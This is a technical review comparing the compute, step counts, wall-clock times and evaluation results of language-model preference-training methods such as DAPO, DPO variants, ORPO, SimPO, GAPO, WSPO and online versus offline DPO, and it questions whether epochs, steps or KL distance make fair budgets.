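RAFT and DAPO both discard some of the responses they sample. RAFT's budget includes the discarded responses, but DAPO's best-known efficiency claim leaves them out. ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in *DAPO* (2025). Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, they reached 50% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model, and DAPO needed only half as many training steps. These steps are gradient updates, and DAPO makes 16 of them for each batch of rollouts.

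Dynamic sampling is one of DAPO's four main changes to GRPO. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the trainer drops every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong, because these would contribute nothing to the gradient. It keeps drawing new prompts until it has 512 usable ones, so each batch contains 8,192 useful responses. The graph of accuracy against steps does not count the dropped responses. When the developers added their changes one at a time, dynamic sampling came last and brought the largest single gain, raising accuracy from 42% to 50%.

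How many rollouts DAPO discarded in that run remains unknown. The description of the method gives no number and notes only that the sampling cost of each batch "is dynamic". Two other papers give an idea of the scale:

- The developers of a mathematics model for Chinese schools report in *Confucius3-Math* (2025) that dynamic sampling generated up to 3 to 9 times more samples for each batch. Some of the surplus was perfectly usable but didn't fit into the batch.
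- *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that step counts reported with dynamic sampling refer to learning steps, and that sampling steps are normally a multiple of these. It gives a factor of 5 as an example, not as a measurement.

These multiples allow a rough check of the "half the steps" claim. The assumptions are that DeepSeek's steps used as many responses as DAPO's and discarded none, that all responses are equally long, and that a rollout takes $2N$ FLOPs per token to generate and $6N$ to train on. Discarded rollouts are not trained on, so they take only $2N$ per token. The following table compares DAPO's totals with those of a run that needs twice as many steps and filters nothing.

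| Rollouts generated for each one kept | DAPO's total rollouts | DAPO's total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 times | 0.5 times |
| 2 | equal | 0.63 times |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 0.75 times |
| 5 | 2.5 times | equal |
| 9 | 4.5 times | 1.5 times |

At multiples between 2 and 5, DAPO uses more rollouts than DeepSeek's run but fewer FLOPs. Above 5, it uses more of both, though it still needs only half the steps. The multiples in the table come from other models and other data, and DeepSeek's batches may have been larger or smaller, so the rows don't estimate what DAPO's run used. They do show that a plausible amount of discarding could cancel DAPO's advantage in steps.

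The multiple also changes during a run. A group of 16 has a 44% chance of being useless if the policy solves the problem 5% or 95% of the time, and an 85% chance at 1% or 99%. As the policy improves, more prompts become too easy, and *DAPO* includes a graph of their share rising during training. At the other extreme, *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) tested DAPO's filter on very hard visual Sudoku puzzles, with 8 rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts. The filter discarded 99.7% of the groups, all because every answer was wrong. At that rate, the trainer must sample more than 300 groups for each one it keeps.

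Discarding prompts may be less wasteful when measured in wall-clock time. DAPO's developers argue that the longest responses usually determine how long generation takes, so generating more responses alongside them adds little time. They also report that a run with dynamic sampling reached the same performance faster than one without it. Their argument holds if the trainer requests enough surplus prompts at the outset. But in their published pseudocode, the trainer draws another batch only after scoring the previous one and finding too few usable prompts, so each extra round adds another wait for the longest response.

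Measurements in *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) suggest that filtering can even save time. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a DAPO step took 26.1 minutes and a GRPO step took 34.3. The same table lists 2,722 petaFLOPs for DAPO and 3,627 for GRPO, but the text refers to figures from that column as rollout counts, so it is unclear whether DAPO's lower figure means less compute or fewer rollouts.

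Some methods avoid most of this waste. ScaleRL drops uninformative groups without replacing them, so it generates no extra rollouts but trains on a smaller batch. It also permanently removes any prompt that the policy has solved at least 90% of the time. Khatri and colleagues found that each of these changes raised the performance ceiling when tested separately. Confucius3-Math saves usable surplus responses for the next batch.

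Ties across a whole group are common when a program checks the answers, because it gives only two possible rewards. A reward model scores each response on a continuous scale, so 16 different responses will almost never all get the same score. In training on human preferences, DAPO's filter would therefore discard almost nothing and bring almost none of the gain it brought in mathematics.

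## Variants of direct preference optimization compared at equal epochs

DPO trains on a fixed dataset, with no group size to choose and no discarded rollouts to count, so it is natural to compare its variants after an equal number of epochs. But equal epochs guarantee only equal data. On the same pairs, one variant may run a reference model that another omits, compute a second gradient before each update, or make twice as many updates.

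### What a method saves by dropping the reference model

For each pair, DPO needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response under both the policy and the reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, count this as four forward passes per batch. Their own method, odds ratio preference optimization, needs two, because it has no reference model. It adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response:

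$$-\log p(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_c)}{1-p(y_c)} - \log \frac{p(y_r)}{1-p(y_r)}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the policy's probability for the response, averaged over its tokens on the log scale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. SimPO (simple preference optimization), also from 2024, needs two forward passes as well. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and asks for a minimum gap $\gamma$:

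$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

ORPO and SimPO run half as many forward passes as DPO, but all three methods run the same backward pass through the policy. ORPO and SimPO therefore use $6N$ FLOPs per token against DPO's $8N$, a saving of a quarter.

Part of even that saving disappears if the trainer stores the reference model's scores:

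| FLOPs per token of the dataset | 1 epoch | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, reference model run in every epoch | $8N$ | $24N$ |
| DPO, reference scores stored | $8N$ | $20N$ |
| ORPO or SimPO | $6N$ | $18N$ |

Storing the reference model's scores saves no arithmetic in a one-epoch run, because the model still has to score every response once. Over three epochs, storing them cuts the advantage of ORPO and SimPO from 25% to 10%. A developer who tries six values of $\beta$ for three epochs each can reuse the scores in all 18 epochs, which cuts the advantage to below 2%.

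ORPO also removes a training stage, which a count of preference epochs doesn't show. DPO normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT, while ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage. If both responses in a pair have $L$ tokens, one epoch of SFT on the chosen responses takes $6NL$ FLOPs per pair and one epoch of DPO takes $16NL$, for a total of $22NL$. One epoch of ORPO takes $12NL$, or 45% less. This saving applies only when training starts from a base model and would otherwise require SFT on the same data.

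By the arithmetic, a reference model should make an epoch 33% longer, but measured increases in training time range from 9% to 55%. In *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), an epoch of training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two B200 GPUs took 1.5 hours with SimPO and about 2.33 hours, or 55% longer, with two variants of DPO that use a reference model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports times for DPO and SimPO on a single H100. DPO took 43% longer on a 1.5-billion-parameter model (20 minutes against 14) but only 9% longer on a 7-billion-parameter model (360 minutes against 330).

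Li's times for IPO suggest that much of this has nothing to do with the reference model. IPO puts the same four log-probabilities as DPO into a different formula, so its arithmetic is practically identical. But it took 30% longer than DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7% less time on the larger one.

### DPO-PoP makes twice as many updates in an epoch

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose a variant of DPO that makes more updates per epoch and also does more work in each one. They start from the idea that some preferences are stronger than others. A label in their dataset compares two preference pairs and records which of them has the clearer winner. The policy must then separate the two responses of the stronger pair by at least as much as it separates those of the weaker pair. If $m$ is the quantity inside DPO's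 sigmoid, $\beta[d(y_c) - d(y_r)]$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

The trainer computes $m_{\text{weak}}$ with a slowly updated copy of the policy, clips it to between 0 and 10, and treats it as a constant, so only the stronger pair contributes a gradient.

Chittepu and colleagues built about 120,000 such comparisons from some 60,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated responses, so one epoch of their method, DPO-PoP, has twice as many steps as one epoch of DPO. In the version that generates the best responses, they match pairs at random, and each preference appears about four times per epoch. The strongest preferences contribute a gradient nearly every time they appear, while the weakest almost never do.

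Chittepu and colleagues also trained the baselines for two epochs to check whether the extra steps explained the improvement. The 3-billion-parameter model ran on four A100 GPUs.

| | DPO, 1 epoch | DPO, 2 epochs | DPO-PoP, 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | 3,790 | 7,580 | 7,595 |
| Responses with a backward pass | 121,280 | 242,560 | 243,040 |
| Responses with only a forward pass | 121,280 | 242,560 | 729,120 |
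| Wall-clock time | 8.37 hours | 16.74 hours | 20.71 hours |

DPO-PoP has almost exactly as many steps and backward passes as two epochs of DPO, but three times as many forward-only passes, because both the reference model and the slow copy of the policy must score the weaker pair. It therefore takes 1.24 times as long as two-epoch DPO and about 2.5 times as long as one-epoch DPO. It also uses 1.5 times as many FLOPs per token as two-epoch DPO ($12N$ against $8N$). The trainer repeated the policy's forward pass during the backward pass to save memory, and counting that work for both methods lowers the ratio to 1.4.

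The steps in this table may not be weight updates. The listed settings (2 pairs per GPU, 4 GPUs, and gradients accumulated over 8 batches) give 64 pairs per update, but 3,790 steps over 121,280 responses is only 16 pairs per step. Any correction would presumably scale all three counts equally, so the match would still hold.

Chittepu and colleagues scored each model by its win rate against plain DPO, with a large reward model as judge. The three baselines were DPO with a fixed margin of 1, DPO with a margin taken from the dataset's ratings, and DPO with each pair's loss weighted by those ratings.

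| Win rate against plain DPO | 1 epoch | 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Margin from ratings | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| Loss weighted by ratings | 53.7% | 59.5% |
| DPO-PoP, random matching | 62.4% | not run |

The ranking of the three baselines reverses completely between one epoch and two. A paper comparing only these three at equal epochs could have reported either ranking, depending on the number of epochs it chose.

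DPO-PoP is ahead in both columns, and Chittepu and colleagues conclude that its gains come from the new objective, not the additional steps. The two-epoch test partly supports this, because additional ordinary DPO steps didn't help the best baseline. But a method can use fewer steps than the 7,600 budgeted, and the best baseline within that budget is the one-epoch run at 61.3%. DPO-PoP leads that run by 1.1 points, and each score has an error margin of about 1.1 points. The two columns also may not be comparable. Plain DPO has no win rate at one epoch or at two, which suggests that it was the opponent at both lengths. If so, the two-epoch baselines faced a different opponent than DPO-PoP did.

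### GAPO does twice the work in each step

Cho and colleagues' GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimization) makes the same number of updates per epoch as SimPO, but each update requires more computation, which counting epochs or steps doesn't measure.

For each batch, GAPO finds the small change to the policy's weights that would most reduce the average gap between chosen and rejected responses. It applies the change temporarily and measures how much each pair's gap shrinks. Pairs whose gap shrinks a lot get less weight in the real update, since a preference this sensitive to a slight change is more likely to come from a wrong label or a superficial feature such as length. SimPO needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. GAPO needs two of each. The first forward and backward passes find the change, the second forward pass measures its effect, and the second backward pass computes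 the update. GAPO therefore uses $12N$ FLOPs per token against SimPO's $6N$, in line with the doubled time that Cho and colleagues measured.

The methods were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The scores are win rates corrected for the judge's preference for long responses. α-DPO is one of the two variants that use a reference model.

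| Time on two B200 GPUs | Method | Epochs | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | SimPO | 1 | 32.1 |
| 1.5 hours | GAPO | 0.5 | 31.5 |
| 1.5 hours | α-DPO | about 0.64 | 28.4 |
| 2.33 hours | α-DPO | 1 | 32.3 |
| 3 hours | SimPO | 2 | 33.0 |
| 3 hours | GAPO | 1 | 35.7 |

GAPO leads SimPO by 3.6 points after one epoch each and by 2.7 points after three hours each, so their ranking is the same by epochs and by wall-clock time. The ranking of α-DPO and SimPO reverses, with α-DPO 0.2 points ahead after one epoch but 3.7 points behind after 1.5 hours.

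GAPO's lead also depends on the budget. With 1.5 hours of training each, SimPO is ahead by 0.6 points. This comparison slightly favors SimPO, because GAPO's score comes from a checkpoint halfway through a run, before the learning rate had finished falling, while SimPO had completed its schedule.

Cho and colleagues point out that GAPO scored 33.0 after three quarters of an epoch, beating SimPO's 32.1 after a full epoch with 25% fewer training examples. But three quarters of a GAPO epoch takes 2.25 hours, 50% longer than a full SimPO epoch. Which method is more efficient depends on the target score. SimPO needed two epochs and 3 hours to reach 33.0, so GAPO reached that score in fewer epochs and less time. Interpolating between GAPO's checkpoints, it would reach 32.1 after about 0.6 epochs, or 1.8 hours, which is fewer examples than SimPO needed but more time.

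The paper describes its test as a wall-clock diagnostic on one recipe, not a hardware-independent study of FLOPs, and leaves other hardware, sequence lengths and further baselines to later work. The size of the lead is also uncertain because the 35.7 comes from the random seed used while developing the method. With three other seeds, GAPO averaged 34.5 and SimPO 31.4 after one epoch, and the best of these SimPO runs scored 33.0, the same as the two-epoch run.

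A second epoch may not be the best use of SimPO's extra training time either. Like GAPO, an older technique called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs the weights before each update and needs two forward and two backward passes. SimPO with SAM scored 34.9, only 0.8 points below GAPO. Cho and colleagues don't report its training time, but with the same number of passes it should take about as long as GAPO. GAPO's lead was larger on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, where it scored 22.7 and SimPO with SAM scored 20.1.

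### Fifty-four minutes against a hundred hours

An older comparison shows what can happen when methods with very different steps run for the same number of them. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, aligned a large model with the help of a small one. They first trained the small model with DPO, then used the change in its log-probabilities as the training signal for the large model. For a response $y$ from a fixed dataset, their method, WSPO, minimises

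$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi^{\text{large}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Training a 7-billion-parameter policy for 5,724 steps at a batch size of 32 on eight H100 GPUs took 54 minutes with WSPO and 95 to 120 hours with PPO, which is 106 to 133 times as long.

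A WSPO step consists of a forward and a backward pass over 32 existing responses, plus forward passes through the reference model and two 1.5-billion-parameter models. This takes about $9N$ FLOPs per token. A PPO step with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model and a critic as large as the policy takes about $18N$, so arithmetic explains only a factor of 2. Most of the remaining difference must come from generating responses token by token, longer responses, several updates per batch, or slow software, but Zhu and colleagues give no breakdown. In the PPO run timed in *Unlocking the Critic*, generation and overheads together took a third of each step. At that share, the factor would be about 3, so the PPO set-up in this comparison was probably far from the fastest available.

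The times also exclude the training of PPO's reward model and WSPO's aligned small model, which Zhu and colleagues leave out because they consider the compute roughly equal. The omission hardly matters next to PPO's 95 hours, but it matters more for WSPO. Three epochs of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model take about 40% as many FLOPs as three epochs of WSPO on the large model, and Zhu and colleagues tried six values of $\beta$.

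The biggest omission is that Zhu and colleagues report no quality score for the timed PPO run. They compared the results of PPO and WSPO only on a toy task that rewarded the policy for writing summaries of 20 to 30 tokens. In that experiment, the small model had been trained with PPO, so WSPO depended on a PPO run that its own training time would not include.

Even so, WSPO is very likely faster at reaching any quality that both methods can reach. PPO would have to get there in about 54 steps to match the time WSPO takes for 5,724. However, the factor of 100 compares the time per step and is little evidence of how much training either method needs. Zhu and colleagues suggest running WSPO before PPO, rather than as a replacement for it, since PPO can explore responses outside the dataset and may improve the policy further.

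### Twenty variants in one code base

All these comparisons come from people testing their own methods. Li's study compares many methods within a single framework, OXRL, where offline runs differ only in the loss function. All models come from the Qwen 2.5 family. The preference pairs consist of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems, so the results concern mathematics with checked answers and may not carry over to human preferences.

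Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 methods, including plain DPO, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. ORPO scored highest at 53.9% and SimPO lowest at 38.2%. To account for chance differences across the 19 comparisons with DPO, Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. ORPO's 4.1-point lead had a p-value of 0.013, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

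Li's data support the claim that nobody could have identified a better variant from five runs per method, which is weaker than Li's conclusion that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and a difference of about four points in the same table was not statistically significant. Both results cast doubt on Li's claim that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. A bug also left the order of the training data unchanged between seeds, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs, so the runs were not fully independent.

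The ranking also changed with model size. The following table gives GSM8K accuracy after three epochs, using corrected results for the runs that Li repeated.

| Accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO is the worst of the offline methods up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The largest model was trained with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights, so both size and training method changed. To separate the two, Li also used LoRA at 3 billion parameters, where it made almost no difference, and attributes the reversal to size.

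Formatting explains part of it. These scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected format, so the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 10.7% here but 62.9% when the program accepts other formats. SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters is also due to formatting. When the program accepts other formats, DPO leads with 85.0% and SimPO drops to fourth of five, with 81.0%.

The hyperparameters probably matter too. Li set SimPO's $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. Zhu and colleagues followed the SimPO project's recommendations and used a $\beta$ of 2.5 or 10. SimPO's update weights each pair in proportion to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two average log-probabilities. With Li's settings, the sigmoid falls only from 0.62 to 0.57 as the gap grows from 0 to 2, so pairs that the policy already separates clearly still get almost as much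 weight. With a $\beta$ of 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 1.375, it falls from 0.80 to 0.03 over the same range. This could explain SimPO's poor results on small models, but not its success on the large one with the same settings.

The recommended values do not guarantee good results either. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, SimPO with a $\beta$ of 2.5 raised Llama 3 8B's Arena-Hard score from 38.9 to 52.2, but the same values lowered the score of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B from 50.3 to zero.

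Hong and colleagues had already found that the ranking of ORPO and DPO on preference data changed with model size. With a reward model as judge, ORPO won 42% of comparisons against DPO at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. An efficiency claim for either method based on the smallest model would have been wrong for the largest.

### Why small gaps make unstable ratios

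Li also reports efficiency as GPU-hours per percentage point gained over the starting model. At 7 billion parameters, the figure is 0.55 for SimPO, 0.75 for DPO and 9.2 for SFT. This makes SFT look about 17 times less efficient than SimPO, although both took 5.5 GPU-hours.

The number is so large because SFT gained only 0.6 points, or about 8 of the 1,319 test questions. If a run costs $C$ and the measured gain $g$ may be off by $\delta$, the cost per point lies anywhere between

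$$\frac{C}{g+\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{C}{g-\delta}$$

A score of 76% on 1,319 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. SimPO's gain of 10 points is large by comparison, so its estimated compute stays between 0.49 and 0.63 GPU-hours per point gained. For SFT, the range starts at about 3 GPU-hours per point and has no upper limit, because the true gain may be zero.

Cost to target has a similar problem wherever the learning curve is nearly flat. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, SimPO's second epoch added 0.9 points in 1.5 hours, or 0.6 points per hour. The scores of the three additional one-epoch runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. At SimPO's second-epoch rate, a difference of that size between seeds equals more than two hours of training, longer than a whole epoch. A claim that one variant reaches a score "twice as fast" can therefore depend on the choice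 of seed.

More runs would reduce this uncertainty, as would tuning every method. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher et al., 2025) compares 17 algorithms while varying the tasks, rewards and hyperparameters. By Li's count, it includes 3,500 runs, about 200 per algorithm, but all at a single model size. It can show how well each method performs when tuned, while Li's benchmark shows how methods with mostly fixed settings respond to model size. Neither design alone would show whether SimPO's weakness on small models disappears with better settings.

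Equal epochs are least informative when one method generates its own responses. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's version of GRPO scored 58.0% and SFT 54.4%. GRPO took 84 minutes on two GPUs and SFT took 14 minutes on one, so the additional 3.6 points required 12 times as many GPU-hours. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO used about 90 times as many GPU-hours as SFT and scored lower. Epoch counts leave out the time GRPO spends generating responses, which is much of its training time. They also leave out the sampling Li had to do before the DPO and SimPO runs could start, when the model generated answers to the 7,473 training problems.

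## Offline against online preference training, with distance from the starting model as the budget

DPO can learn from a fixed dataset or from responses generated during training. In online DPO, the policy generates two or more responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the trainer applies the DPO loss to the best and the worst. Iterative DPO does the same in a few large rounds. Both can start from the same preference labels as offline DPO. Offline DPO uses the labels to update the policy directly, while the online methods use them to train the reward model that scores the policy's new responses. A comparison can therefore hold the labels constant, but no unit makes the comparison even in every other respect.

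### What each side pays for

Take responses of $L$ tokens and let every model have $N$ parameters. Offline DPO uses $16NL$ FLOPs on each pair. If online DPO generates $K$ responses per prompt, it uses $4KNL$ to generate and score them, then the same $16NL$ to train on the chosen pair. The ratio of the two costs per step is

$$\frac{c_{\text{online}}}{c_{\text{offline}}} = \frac{16 + 4K}{16} = 1 + \frac{K}{4}$$

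An online DPO step takes 1.5 times as many FLOPs as an offline step with two responses per prompt, and three times as many with eight. With eight, online DPO uses less compute only if it reaches the target in under a third of the steps that offline DPO needs. It also needs a reward model before its first step. Training one takes $12NL$ FLOPs per preference pair per epoch, three quarters as many as offline DPO.

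Other units favour one method more strongly. Offline DPO uses no new samples or reward-model queries, so counting either favours it however poor its results are, while counting optimizer steps favours online DPO. If a compute count includes generating the responses in the offline dataset, that adds $4NL$ per pair.

### How the target decides the winner

An older set of timings shows that online training can be faster even though each step takes more work. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained language models on artificial tasks in which shorter responses were better. In the Min Length task, the responses in the preference data resembled those of the starting model. In Skew Length, the researchers cut 95% of the responses to short random lengths, which made the data quite different from the starting model's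 output. Each run used one A40 GPU. The comparison included DPO, PPO and reward-weighted regression (RWR), which imitates the policy's own responses and gives more weight to those with higher rewards.

| Method | Min Length: final length | Min Length: time | Skew Length: final length | Skew Length: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 | 1.3 hours | 11.8 | 0.12 hours |
| Online DPO | 1.0 | 0.4 hours | 0.0 | 0.4 hours |
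| PPO | 20.5 | 4.84 hours | 15.8 | 7.26 hours |
| RWR | 65.5 | 15.5 hours | 15.8 | 15.5 hours |

On Min Length, both versions of DPO reached the same average length, but online DPO took less than a third of the time. On Skew Length, which version does better depends on the target length. Only online DPO reaches zero, but offline DPO reaches 12 within 0.12 hours, while online DPO may take up to 0.4 hours. These are convergence times, so it is unclear when online DPO passed 12. It would have had to do so in the first 30% of its run to beat offline DPO.

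The offline result on Skew Length is also very uncertain, with an average of 11.8 and a spread of 14.0 in the paper's table. Since lengths can't be negative, some offline runs probably ended close to zero and others far above the average.

The times appear to exclude reward-model training. The paper's settings include a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a reward model of 410 million. If the length tasks used this combination, an epoch of reward-model training would take about 22% as many FLOPs as an epoch of offline DPO on the same pairs. Including this training is unlikely to eliminate online DPO's 0.9-hour lead on Min Length. On Skew Length, it would strengthen the case for offline DPO at the easier target.

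Online DPO probably needed fewer steps because its training pairs were updated as the policy changed. When the best responses are rare under the starting model, a fixed dataset soon compares responses that the policy no longer produces. In a third task, the starting model already tended to produce responses of the best length, and all methods did about equally well. Tajwar and colleagues report no times for this task, but when quality is equal, the method that generates no responses during training should usually need the least compute.

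Reusing responses narrows the difference in compute. If the trainer makes $T$ updates on each batch of responses, the compute ratio above falls to $1 + K/(4T)$. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments on the Min Length task, PPO with eight updates per batch did about as well as PPO with one after the same number of gradient steps, using only an eighth as many new responses. Best-of-N training, which like RAFT imitates only the best response, improved with two updates per batch but got worse with heavy reuse, probably because it has no equivalent of PPO's clipping.

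### Online and offline training at equal KL distance

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used KL distance from the SFT model as the budget rather than compute. They asked whether online or offline training gives better responses at the same KL distance.

The experiments used four tasks based on public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model replaced human judges, both to relabel every pair in the datasets and to evaluate the trained policies later. Online training used a separate preference model learned from the relabelled pairs, while offline training fitted the policy to those pairs directly. The policies and the learned preference models had 770 million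 parameters each.

Both sides used the IPO loss. With $d(y)$ again standing for the log-probability of a response under the policy minus that under the reference model, it has the form

$$\big(d(y_c) - d(y_r) - g\big)^2$$

where $g$ is the gap that training aims for. The only difference was the source of the responses, which came either from the dataset or from the current policy.

Online and offline training did not get the same amount of tuning. The online runs used a single setting, based partly on earlier tuning on the summarisation task, and ran for 4,000 steps. For the offline runs, Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the strength of the pull towards the reference model and the number of steps (4,000 or 20,000), then pooled all the checkpoints. This favours offline training because the best of many noisy checkpoints tends to look better than it is.

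Online training generally had higher win rates than offline training at equal KL distance from the starting model, and its peak win rate was higher on all four tasks. The difference between the peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two tasks.

A KL budget leaves out generating responses and training the preference model, so this result doesn't show that online training takes less compute or time. As a rough estimate from the step counts, 4,000 online steps with two responses per prompt take about as many FLOPs as 6,000 offline steps. The longest offline runs therefore used over three times as much compute as the online runs, not counting the preference model. The totals would be equal only if training that model took as much compute as another 14,000 offline steps. The online run would take longer than the longest offline runs only if each online step took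 more than five times as long as an offline step, again leaving out the preference model.

So a lack of compute probably doesn't explain why offline training fell short. But Tang and colleagues do not report how soon each method reached a modest win rate, and offline training may well reach one with less compute.

Another of their experiments shows that the same data can give different results depending on its order. They saved all the pairs from the online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from numerical noise. When the pairs were shuffled, the results were little better than ordinary offline training on three of the tasks. On Chat Arena, they were much closer to those of online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

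A shuffled run and an ordered run of the same length use the same number of steps, samples and FLOPs, so none of these units can explain the difference in their results. The runs differ in how well the responses match the policy when it trains on them. High-quality data did not make up for a mismatch. When Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the responses of fully trained online policies, the new policy improved only slightly on the SFT model.

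### Whether KL distance is a fair budget

KL distance has some appeal as a unit because it doesn't depend on the hardware and researchers can measure it for any method with the same starting model. However, it is a result of training, not a resource that a developer pays for, and methods differ greatly in how much of it they need.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model generates $n$ responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, but the extra generation and scoring must be repeated for every answer after deployment. As in the later experiments by Tang and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model replaced human judges and supplied the labels for training smaller models.

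With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization against the learned reward model continued. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. PPO needed far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve and to pass its peak. Yet when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned reward model's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO eventually peaked higher. Best-of-n is therefore the more efficient method by KL distance, but that is a poor guide to which method can reach the higher score.

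Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance is an inadequate measure of how much optimization has taken place, and that researchers should not use it to compare different algorithms. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL distance without improving the responses. A small, well-aimed change can also alter its behaviour a lot.

The KL distance for best-of-n usually comes from a formula, with no need to measure it:

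$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats, the natural-log equivalent of bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most make the good answer certain, which is a KL distance of $\log 2$, or 0.69, but the formula keeps growing with $n$.

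| Responses ($n$) | KL distance by the formula | True KL distance with two equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |

For long open-ended responses, the formula's error is usually negligible because the model almost never generates the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the likeliest response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for $n = 64$ is below 0.01. The formula is least reliable for short answers, such as yes or no. Correcting it would make best-of-n look even more KL-efficient, so the finding by Gao and colleagues still holds.

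KL distance also relates to compute differently in each method. In best-of-n sampling, going from 4 to 64 responses takes 16 times as much generation but increases the KL distance only fivefold. Doubling the distance from there, from 3.17 to 6.35 nats, would take about 1,550 responses, or 24 times as many. In PPO without a KL penalty, the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling it takes only about 1.4 times as many steps. Converting KL distance into compute therefore stretches the best-of-n curve far more than the PPO curve, and the amount of stretching changes along the curve, so no fixed amount of compute per nat can correct for it.

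Tang and colleagues' comparison is less vulnerable to this objection because both sides used the same loss and the same starting model. But the two sides may still change the model in different ways. Tajwar and colleagues found that offline training on pairs can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise the probability of responses outside the dataset, which may be good or bad. Offline training may therefore use some of its KL budget on changes that don't help. The finding that online training reaches a higher peak is more robust, because the height of the peak doesn't depend on the unit of comparison.

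### How much KL distance is useful

A KL budget can also be too large. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether models trained offline get worse past a certain distance from the starting model, even though offline methods have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. For each combination of model size and loss, they tried seven strengths of the pull towards the reference model, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

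With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance grew, though the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. When the pull toward the starting model was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies mostly did best after about a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per epoch, so the peak could be slightly earlier or later. A comparison after one full epoch can therefore measure how fast each method declines. In such a case, stopping the run at its peak would have given a better policy with about a quarter of the steps, FLOPs and time.

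Using the same $\beta$ for every method doesn't equalise the KL distance either. IPO generally ended closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC at the same $\beta$, and the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger ones did. Comparing methods at equal KL distance therefore requires measuring the distance rather than inferring it from $\beta$.
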